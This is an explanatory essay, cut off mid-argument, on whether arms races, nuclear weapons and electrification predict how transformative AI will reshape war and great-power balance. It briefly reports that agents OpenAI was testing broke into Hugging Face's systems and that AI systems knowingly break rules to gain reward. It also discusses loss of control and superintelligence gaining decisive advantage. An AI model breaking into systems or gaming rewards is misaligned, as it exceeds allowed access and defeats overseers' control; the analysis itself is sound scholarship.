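# Can past arms races and military technologies predict how transformative AI will change conflict and power?

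## What is being predicted, and how precedents are used to predict it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of how it will affect war and the balance of power between states draw largely on precedents such as the arms races of the twentieth century, the atomic bomb, electricity, the computer and the steam engine. Political scientists, defence analysts and AI companies all use such precedents, but they reach very different conclusions. They disagree about how capable AI will become and how soon, and about which past events, if any, resemble the arrival of transformative AI closely enough to support a forecast.

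The historian Niall Ferguson, writing in The Free Press, calls the AI competition between the United States and China one of two "barely controlled" races and compares the moment with the early nuclear age. An analyst who accepts that label will ask how often arms races, meaning abnormally fast, competitive military build-ups by two or more rivals, have ended in war. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, instead class AI with electricity and the computer, and expect broad, delayed military effects that favour countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, suggest that the closest analogue may be the first years of the Cold War, when new weapons forced governments to rethink security and the world came through with "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck". AI can also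 be classed with past changes in the pace of economic growth. OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* compares it with the agricultural revolution, which took millennia, the industrial revolution, which took centuries, and the internet revolution, which took decades, and expects AI to transform the world in a few years.

The same rivalry therefore supports forecasts of war, of slow change, of a dangerous period that careful statecraft might survive, and of upheaval faster than any government plans for. Some authors make several of these forecasts at once. Just before their Cold War comparison, Pruet and colleagues observe that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons did. They also consider a scenario in which, by 2030, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The US plans to build twelve Columbia-class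 submarines to carry part of its nuclear deterrent. In this scenario, before the last of them is first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. These comparisons can all hold because they concern different outcomes.

### Four outcomes

Forecasts about AI and conflict concern at least four things: how likely war between major powers becomes, who gains power, how quickly the change arrives, and how armed forces fight. A precedent that helps predict one of these can be nearly useless for another. Electrification changed how navies fought in the First World War, through wireless telegraphy and the electric firing of guns, but no standard account of the war's origins lists it as a cause. It is therefore good evidence about how a technology spreads through armed forces but poor evidence about whether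 a new technology makes war more likely.

The history of preventive war, by contrast, bears on whether war breaks out, and hardly at all on how soon an army could use AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have attacked rivals they expected to gain a decisive advantage in power. The three authors are unsure how far this precedent applies to AI, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing attacking a nuclear-armed state over its data centres. Still, they think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a permanent lead.

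Even the list of actors who might gain power is uncertain. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private US investment in 2024. Firms hold the best systems and understand them better than regulators do. The Manhattan Project is a weak guide to this situation because it was a state monopoly from the start.

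Precedents for how wars are fought can come from outside the military. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, warns of a "flash war", in which two sides' automated systems react to each other and do serious harm before any human can intervene. He models this on the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

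### What kind of AI, and what kind of lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, though authors differ on how capable it must be. Rendall and colleagues require it to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Brundage avoids the term in his argument because people use it to mean so many things. He instead predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. It might follow AGI quickly if AI systems improved AI faster and faster, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

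Transformative AI differs from both because it is defined by its effects. A system could in principle transform the economy while being worse than people at many things. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes it more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", and concentrates on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. These differences affect the choice of precedent. Someone who uses electricity as a precedent and someone who expects superintelligence may be forecasting different machines, so evidence against one forecast may not count against the other.

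A general-purpose technology is used across the whole economy and prompts many further inventions. Ding and Dafoe take three defining traits from economists. First, the technology has great scope for continual improvement. Second, it is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it and that they use it for many purposes. Screws don't meet this test because, although every factory has them, they are only used to fasten things. Third, it has strong complementarities with other technologies, so most of the benefit comes after people redesign the things around it. Aircraft engines improved for decades and changed war, but they have too few uses to qualify, and nuclear weapons have even fewer.

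This definition is one reason specialists resist the phrase "AI arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a single weapon system. They accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI. The distinction matters when applying statistics from past arms races to AI, because commercial investment in AI would not count as a military build-up.

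A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues report a worry that superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its missile submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this.

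These questions have become more urgent as AI systems have grown more capable. By the autumn of 2026, AI coding agents were doing a crucial part of the engineering of AI itself, which Rendall and colleagues describe as arguably the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. According to Segal, the US armed forces have used Anthropic's model Claude in support of operations in Iran. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but many researchers now expect AGI within a decade.

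### Base rates and analogies

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If a hypothetical historian listed forty arms races and found that ten had ended in war, the base rate would be 25%. A forecaster could start from 25% for the next arms race and then adjust for its particular circumstances. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gives the usual case for this method. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo held that this "outside view" is likely to give more realistic estimates than reasoning from the details of the case at hand, given equal skill. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and adjust it.

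A historical analogy is an inference from one or a few past cases, based on stated similarities to the new one. A base rate, by contrast, requires no theory of why the outcome happened, only a rule for what counts as a case and enough cases to count. It goes wrong when the cases are few or the new event does not belong among them. An analogy can work with a single case, but the similarities have to include whatever caused the outcome. It also yields no frequency, so readers have trouble telling a strong analogy from one that is only vivid.

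Cold War arms control has been used to support opposite conclusions about treaties on military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts the American and Soviet nuclear build-up, invites readers to substitute AI for nuclear weapons in the account, and treats nuclear policy as "a satisfactory template" for controlling military AI. A paper in the Information Series of the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that Moscow cheated on its agreements, as Germany had on the Treaty of Versailles, and that Beijing would sign an AI treaty in order to cheat as well. Neither reading follows from the precedent alone. To choose between them, one would have to list arms-control agreements, decide what counts as cheating, and count how often it occurred, which would turn the analogy into a base rate. One would also have to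 judge whether treaties on warheads are similar enough to a treaty on software to be counted together.

Analogies also have uses that involve no prediction. Hatz found that many authors turn to nuclear history for concepts, for warnings about approaches that failed, and for proof that statesmen once took radical proposals seriously, such as the 1946 plan to place atomic energy under international control. These uses don't require AI to closely resemble a bomb. Her defence of the analogy is persuasive for these uses, but it does not extend to forecasts. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons may undermine a prediction that AI rivals will deter each other, even if the vocabulary of deterrence remains useful.

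An argument can also rest on the differences between AI and a precedent. Brundage points out that the Cold War reached a fairly stable balance only after a long period in which strategists worked out doctrines and the two militaries learned to talk to each other. With AI, he argues, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. If the Cold War was survivable because both sides had time to adapt, a precedent that reassures most people is a reason to worry about AI.

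### One event, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a man of fifty will live to eighty. He smokes, he cycles to work, and both his parents lived past ninety. Each of these facts puts him in a group with a different death rate, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer uses. This is the reference-class problem. Philosophers usually treated it as a flaw in the theory that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every theory of probability informative enough to guide action faces some version of it. His answer is that probability is fundamentally conditional. The man has one chance of survival given that he smokes and another given that he cycles, but no single chance independent of any description. On this view, the insurer doesn't need to find the one true number, but still has to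 decide which number to act on.

The probability that AI rivalry leads to war is likewise incomplete until we specify how we are describing the rivalry. It may be one figure if we treat the rivalry as an arms race, and another if we treat it as a contest between two sides with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. We could combine the descriptions, but each one we add leaves fewer past cases. There have been many arms races, few between nuclear-armed states, and none in which the prize was superintelligence. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, advises in its textbook that the cases should be meaningfully analogous but need not come from the same category. That is sensible, but forecasters must still use judgement to choose the cases.

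Freitas-Groff shows how much the choice of reference class can change a forecast. He estimates the chance of human extinction, a more extreme outcome than war, and calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise, but he uses the method discussed here. The weighted average chance of extinction is about 0.005% when he classes AGI with other suggested threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovae, and 6.7% when he classes it with the arrival of a more capable species, where the record includes the large animals that died out after humans reached them. Across all his ways of combining classes, the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

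One of his classes consists of earlier inventions that seemed threatening, none of which ended humanity. Plain counting would give a probability of zero, which nobody should believe on so short a record. He therefore starts from a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which treats the unknown rate as open and lets the cases narrow it. After *n* cases without the outcome, the estimate is

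0.5 / (*n* + 1).

Even within one class of precedents, the estimated probability of something that has never happened depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides up history. Counting seven threatening inventions gives an estimate of about 6%, while counting eighty gives about 0.6%. Freitas-Groff runs the calculation both on single inventions and on whole categories of them, and his estimates span almost exactly that range, from 0.61% to 6.33%. Estimating a base rate for war between states armed with superintelligence poses the same difficulty.

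Classifying the outcomes of precedents also takes judgement. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects and with fifty years of computing for its continuity. It also lists seven great transitions, from writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed every one. The list includes the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492. European states absorbed it, but the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive it, which is the outcome that matters for forecasting who gains power.

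Critics call the result "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low figure. He is right about that, but judging which classes are more plausible requires an argument about causes. Ding and Dafoe concede this about electricity, saying that whether its lessons apply to AI depends on how similar the technologies are and how closely military competition today resembles that of the late nineteenth century.

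Four positions have formed around these choices. The first is that AI will change armed forces slowly, as electricity and computing did, because organisations and industries must change before the technology pays off. The second is that nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because they too threatened to upset the balance between great powers and forced governments to invent new ways of avoiding war. The third is that AI has no military precedent, because no earlier technology could take over the work of thinking or help build its own successor. The fourth is that forecasters should start with causes and limits, such as the supply of chips or the difficulty of finding a submarine, and choose a past case later, if at all.

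## The view that AI will change armies slowly, as electricity and computing did

The argument for slow change is that several things must happen before militaries can use a new technology in war. Manufacturers have to make it cheap and reliable, engineers have to redesign other equipment around it, and officers have to change how they work. A better version of the technology does not by itself speed up these steps. Ding and Dafoe give the fullest military version of the argument and test it on the electrification of armies and navies between the mid-1800s and the end of the First World War.

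### Why weapons are a poor guide

Most research on military innovation concerns weapons and other fairly narrow advances, such as the aircraft carrier. These have few uses, which observers can usually list early. Nuclear fission had essentially one military application, the bomb, although nobody foresaw all of the bomb's effects on strategy. A computer's ability to process large amounts of data, by contrast, is useful for targeting, logistics, code-breaking and much else. Its effect on an army is the sum of many separate changes, most of which depend on further inventions. Ding and Dafoe conclude that AI's effect on armies probably won't come from a single decisive weapon.

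Electrification gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and electric firing for guns, not the electrical weapons that people at the time had predicted. One publication predicted in 1889 that engines would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and another predicted rays of destruction in 1896. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. Ding and Dafoe think the present interest in killer robots repeats the mistake, and they expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support.

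They also expect an indirect effect. A general-purpose technology raises productivity across the economy, and a more productive economy makes more and better weapons. They rely on the political scientist Michael Beckley, who analysed hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively, beyond any advantage of size. Both effects should arrive late and favour forces with close ties to a strong civilian industry in the technology, because civilians have far more uses for it and therefore make most of the improvements.

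### Electricity as the test case

A history of electricity alone could show that armies adopted it slowly, but not why, since armies of the period may have adopted everything slowly. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare electricity with the submarine, which appeared in the same decades and also disrupted war at sea, but had few civilian uses. If forces adopted the two technologies at different speeds, or different countries gained from them, the period and the general character of the forces are unlikely to be the cause.

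The speeds of adoption did differ. The US Navy introduced the *Holland*, usually considered the first modern submarine, in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet. Ding and Dafoe trace two electrical innovations, comparing for each a service that adopted it early with one that adopted it late.

| Innovation | Underlying advance | First military version | First use in war | Widespread use |
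| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio, navies | Radio waves demonstrated, 1888 | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Royal Navy's "patchy global network", 1914 |
| Radio, air forces | Same | 1916–18 | First World War, very ineffective | Germany, 1938 |
| Electric firing, navies | Alternating-current motor, 1886 | British navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 |
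| Electric firing, armies | Same | Electric miniguns, 1950s | Vietnam War, 1960s | 10,000 US miniguns, 1960s |

Radio took 26 years to get from the laboratory to wide use in the navy that adopted it fastest, and fifty years in an air force. The record for guns is less clear, since the British navy was firing them electrically more than a decade before the motor that supposedly made this possible. Two innovations are also a small sample, because electricity has hundreds of uses. But the histories behind the dates do show the delays that the theory predicts. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their ships. Skilled people were also scarce. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills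 earned about $100.

The argument about who gains is based on that dependence on civilians. Until 1898 the US military built its electrical projects around direct current while civilian industry moved to alternating current. Keeping separate power systems became expensive, and the army eventually adopted the civilian standard.

Britain and Russia provide the sharpest contrast. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930, and it had no leading electrical companies. When war cut off imports of transformers and measuring instruments, its factories could not replace them. The Russian military had tried hard to adopt electricity, training scientists and subsidising firms. It became so good at electric mines that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, and it pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904. Yet the army was still not electrified. At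 Tannenberg in 1914, Germany captured 100,000 Russian soldiers. George Back, a chief signal officer in the US Army, and the military historian George Thompson attribute the defeat largely to an almost total lack of signal communication. One of the two main Russian armies there had 25 telephones. German commanders could read detailed Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the expertise to encrypt their messages.

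Russian submarines did much better. The best classes matched foreign designs, and one class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank fifteen. Ding and Dafoe infer that general backwardness cannot explain Russia's electrical failure. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because counts of sunken ships depend on how many targets came past, and a diesel-electric submarine is itself an electrical machine. The second point also partly supports their argument, since it suggests that a small group of specialists was enough for one electrical use but far too small for hundreds.

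The evidence for the factory effect is weaker. Mass production helped decide the Second World War, in which American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. But the 46% rise in American energy use between 1939 and 1944 that Ding and Dafoe quote includes fuels as well as primary electricity. The rise is evidence that industrial capacity wins long wars, but only weak evidence that electrification does.

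### Who gains from a new technology

Ding extends the argument from armies to the rise and fall of great powers in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Working through the economic histories, he found that the spread of a technology across the whole economy mattered much more than dominance of the leading sectors, meaning new industries that grow fast and become very large. He opposes the view that a country rises by dominating the leading sectors of its time. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he lists the usual examples given for that view: Britain and cotton textiles in the first industrial revolution, Germany and chemicals in the second, and cars or consumer electronics in the later contest between the United States and Japan.

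Ding's best example is how the United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914. He told The Wire China that the United States was then far from the scientific frontier, and that Britain and Germany led in chemical innovation. American manufacturers excelled at making interchangeable parts. New machine tools let them cut wood and metal so precisely that any copy of a part would fit any copy of the product, so workers no longer had to file each piece by hand. A machine tool that shapes parts for rifles can be adjusted to shape them for sewing machines or bicycles, so the gains spread from one industry to the next. Ding gives much of the credit to institutions that trained more ordinary engineers, such as technical schools, and to common standards that let one firm use another's methods.

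If he is right, counting breakthroughs is a poor way to forecast which country AI will strengthen. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s without overtaking the United States, and by 2000–05 the American economy had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan, by Ding and Dafoe's calculation. For AI, they would look more at how many competent engineers a country's armed forces can draw on than at its star researchers. The theory explains economic leadership, which makes it a weaker guide to war. The United States had overtaken Britain economically by 1914 and still had a small army, so turning economic power into military power took further decisions.

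The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that two factors determine how a military innovation spreads and who benefits. The first is how much money it requires, which depends on the cost of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the components. The second is how far a force has to change its recruitment, training, doctrine and careers to use the innovation well. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits favours rich powers that are already strong, but one that requires deep reorganisation can change which powers are strongest, because old and successful organisations resist it most. Carrier warfare required both a lot of money and deep reorganisation. Britain built the first carriers, but the American and Japanese navies worked out how to mass them as a striking force, and few others managed it. Suicide bombing costs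 very little, yet many long-established militant groups never adopted it, while newer groups with fewer settled habits did.

This adoption-capacity theory has ambiguous implications for AI. In 2018 Horowitz suggested that if commercial firms keep driving AI, and military algorithms stay close to civilian ones, the technology will spread quickly and could narrow the gap between the United States and other countries, including China. He also noted that computing might cost too much for all but the wealthiest countries. Ding and Dafoe reject the argument that AI's spread would narrow the gap. They argue that access to an algorithm should not count as adoption, just as buying one dynamo did not electrify an army. But they disagree with Horowitz less than this suggests, because they accept that some uses of AI will require much more reorganisation than others, as wireless did compared with searchlights.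 Horowitz's theory can be applied to each use separately, while theirs identifies the civilian industry behind AI as a factor that affects every use.

### Why the gains come late

The evidence on delay is better for economies than for armies, because economists can measure output. In a 2004 study, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts measured steam's contribution to British growth using growth accounting, which divides a country's growth among its sources. He estimated that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at roughly 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Much of the increase came from high-pressure engines, which arrived long after Watt's.

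American electrification took off in the 1920s, some forty years after the first practical light bulbs and power stations. The economist Paul David traced the delay to how factories adopted electricity. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved owners little, so many were in no hurry to switch. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building around the flow of production, which also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. Firms could not plan the new layout in advance and had to find it by experiment, industry by industry.

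Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, draws a general pattern from such cases in "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence: A Historical Perspective", his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. General-purpose technologies eventually affect almost everything, including war, but they do so gradually and at different times in different places. He then asks whether AI's effects might go beyond those of a general-purpose technology.

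Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. They were responding to articles that expected AI to transform military power within ten or twenty years, and they think such forecasts confuse fast progress in a field with fast adoption by armed forces. But the date depends on the precedent chosen. Counting from 2012, a delay as long as the British navy's with radio (26 years) would end in 2038, and one as long as the air forces' (fifty years) would end in 2062. The history they describe is much stronger evidence for a delay than for any particular length of delay.

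### AI as normal technology

The best-known civilian statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to have effects on that scale but to spread by the same process as earlier technologies. They divide that process into invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on them), adoption by individuals and firms, and diffusion through society, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit.

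Safety concerns are one limit on how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about fifty uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still relied on simple methods that were decades old. Complex models are hard to test fully before use. A tool made by the health-software company Epic to detect sepsis looked accurate in internal trials but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone had already spotted the problem.

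The need to learn from real-world experience also limits how quickly AI can be put to use. AlphaZero surpassed the best human chess players after hours of games against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process has taken over two decades because their mistakes can kill people. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so each one has to work out for itself how to use a new tool. For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

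How far any of this applies to armies is uncertain, because the two authors exclude military AI, citing classified capabilities and "unique dynamics". The case for slow change is somewhat weaker for armies, since many of the obstacles to adoption they describe are civilian rules, such as the regulation of medical devices and the EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems. The argument about unwritten knowledge applies to armies more easily. So does the problem of practice, perhaps with greater force, since an army can test its methods against a real enemy only in war.

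### Does software escape the delay?

AI apps can spread faster than electricity did because they don't need new cable laid to every farm. In the United States, electricity reached farm households more than thirty years after it reached cities, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). The same report puts the share of US employees who use AI at work at 40%, double the share two years earlier. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one elite college had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and attributes the speed partly to low cost, since students already had the devices and the service was free.

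Broader comparisons are less dramatic. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) measures the time from each technology's breakthrough to its first usable product. Electricity took fourteen years, from Edison's lamp and first power station to the Niagara transmission line of 1896. The microcomputer took six years, as did AI, counted from AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012, to OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019. The personal computer and AI each then took about four years to reach a mass standard. In the fifth and sixth years after the first usable product, between 39 and 45% of American adults were using generative AI. Household internet access had reached that share by year five, but personal computer ownership took until year 22 and electric service until year 26. By this measure, AI has spread much faster than electricity and roughly as fast as the internet, but the comparison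 depends on treating GPT-2, which few people outside research ever used, as equivalent to the Niagara line.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures are the wrong measure because they ignore how much people use the technology. In August 2024 about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most did so infrequently, and their essay puts the share of work hours spent using it at between 0.5 and 3.5%. A personal computer was also expensive, so someone who bought one probably meant to use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

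The distinction is sound, but the last example is also evidence against their view. They report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to them automatically. Users did not have to learn anything or change their habits. A software supplier can sometimes make such a change almost overnight, while no power company could have rewired its customers' factories that quickly. The figure for work hours is also from 2024, too old to settle how intensively people use AI now.

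Reported AI use in the US varies widely by sector, from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An army contains both kinds of work. Intelligence analysts and planning staffs work mainly with documents and data, as people in the information sector do, while the crews who maintain tanks and ships have more in common with builders. AI will therefore probably reach headquarters well before it changes how a brigade fights, which fits Ding and Dafoe's forecast about where the effects will fall.

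Productivity figures cannot yet settle whether AI's effects will come slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's sympathisers point to ordinary GDP growth, but *AI and the Two Margins of Work* finds that sustained investment also came before widespread productivity gains with earlier technologies. An observer of electricity in 1900 would have seen flat productivity statistics. Private AI investment in the US reached $286 billion in 2025, more than two and a half times the 2024 figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, observes that the absence of large effects so far is consistent with slow integration. That absence is equally consistent with the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which measured gains stay low while firms pay to reorganise, then rise.

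### Could AI do the work of adoption?

A more serious objection is that AI could help with its own adoption. Electricity was slow to change industry because people had to redesign factories around it. A sufficiently capable AI system could write the software that connects it to old equipment, draft the new procedures and train the staff. The same review reports the argument that slow-spreading technologies of the past may be no guide to systems that speed up their own integration. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

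This objection is strong because it relies on the slow view's own theory, that general-purpose technologies take effect late because they need complementary inventions. If those inventions become cheaper and faster to develop, the delay should shrink. If an AI system could also take over an existing job, reading the same reports and using the same software as the analyst it replaced, an army might need to reorganise very little at first. AI would then spread more like the submarine, which navies added to their fleets within about a decade, than like the dynamo.

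Defenders of this view reply that the hardest barriers to adoption lie outside the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what individual users must learn from changes to structures, organisations and laws, which often require collective action. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a process that were not holding it back. The US Navy's fifteen years with radio are a military example of resistance from within an organisation. Captains objected because a working radio threatened their authority, and a better one would have threatened it more.

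The strength of this reply depends on which barriers cause most of the delay. AI can plausibly shorten delays caused by a lack of skill, such as the army's shortage of electricians. It can do less about delays caused by disputes over authority, unless an enemy's success forces a decision. No historical case can show what the mix of barriers will be for AI, because no earlier technology could itself supply the missing skill.

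Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that AI research was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, the cycle that would drive an intelligence explosion. That judgement has held up poorly, since AI coding agents were doing much of the engineering of AI a year later. They do not think their main argument depends on this judgement, because improving an AI system's design would not remove barriers outside the system. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

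Kapoor and Narayanan make a larger concession about attack in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They limit the argument from slow diffusion to AI's economic effects, and note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They mainly have criminals and terrorists in mind, but the same is true of a state's hackers. A small cyber unit with a capable model could break into a rival's power grid while the rest of its army was still learning to use AI for logistics.

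## The view that nuclear weapons are the closest precedent

The atomic bomb changed relations between the great powers when the United States had only a handful of bombs, and years before armies had reorganised around them. Those who see nuclear weapons as the closest precedent for AI think one country could similarly upset the balance of power with a few very capable systems, while most of its economy and army still worked much as before. If so, that country's rivals could take little reassurance from how slowly electricity spread through factories and fleets.

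### What the comparison claims

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons combines four claims: AI could become strategically important very suddenly, it could cause a catastrophe, the greatest danger comes from rivalry between two powers, and governments will need new doctrine to manage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes all four. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They consider electricity, ordinary software and the printing press useful precedents, but think none conveys what AI could do to national security. They prefer to compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also add to a country's power and can kill on a vast scale.

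Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the sudden change to come from "superweapons", which could give a state either of two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might be able to destroy a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear even those, perhaps because it could find every submarine and mobile launcher. AI could lead to either advantage by speeding up research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human pace. Even if the copies produced only a tenfold speed-up, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

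The catastrophes that Hendrycks and colleagues fear include losing control of AI development. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues expect less caution in an AI race, where they think governments might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

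*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026), a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, is mainly about the rivalry between the United States and China. Ferguson likens the present to the four years from August 1945 when only the United States had the bomb, though he calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". His evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system used to run firewalls. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months. Until then, Ferguson argues, China has reason to fear a disastrous American cyberattack and might act first. Its most obvious move would be to take control of Taiwan, where nearly all of the most advanced chips are made, perhaps just by asserting a right to collect customs duties there. He compares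 the crisis that could follow to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The years Ferguson chose do not support this forecast by themselves, because the Soviet Union did not attack the United States to end its nuclear monopoly. He stresses how restrained Truman's administration was and sees much less restraint in Washington today, so his forecast depends at least as much on his judgement of present leaders as on the precedent.

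Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI think new doctrine is the most important part of the comparison. They compare AI with the whole "spectrum of powerful new technologies" of the early Cold War, which would include long-range missiles and early computers as well as the bomb. Adapting to these took decades of work, new academic disciplines and close cooperation between political leaders and technical experts. This comparison is easier to defend than one with nuclear weapons alone, because a group of technologies can have as many uses as AI does. But it also predicts less, because it implies that governments will have to rethink security but doesn't indicate what they will decide.

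In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, expects AI to affect nuclear forces because it can help track targets that survive by moving or hiding, such as submarines and many missiles. He compares this to American car insurers, which give discounts to customers who install a phone app and can work out from its data who is driving and whether someone drives differently after an hour in a pub. Armed forces can similarly combine data from phones, drones and satellites to follow a moving target.

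Bracken argues that even if AI is nothing like a nuclear weapon, it could make nuclear war more likely by exposing the weapons each side relies on for retaliation. He also thinks no advantage in these technologies lasts long, because rivals copy it or find something better. That view is hard to reconcile with the fear of a permanent monopoly.

### From mutual destruction to mutual sabotage

The most developed inference from nuclear history to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues model on mutual assured destruction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how the nuclear doctrine gradually formed. In the 1940s and 1950s, American policy aimed to preserve a lead in nuclear weapons. As the lead narrowed, strategists considered the advantages of striking first, and then of a secure second-strike capability. By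 the early 1960s the United States had lost much of its lead, and the doctrine became that neither side could win a nuclear war, so neither should start one. Both sides still sought an advantage through larger weapons, missiles with several warheads and better defences. The resulting instability led them to negotiate arms-control treaties.

The argument for MAIM starts with a state that tries to build superintelligence to dominate its rivals. Every other country is in danger if the state loses control of the system, and the state may be able to dictate to them if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have a motive to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

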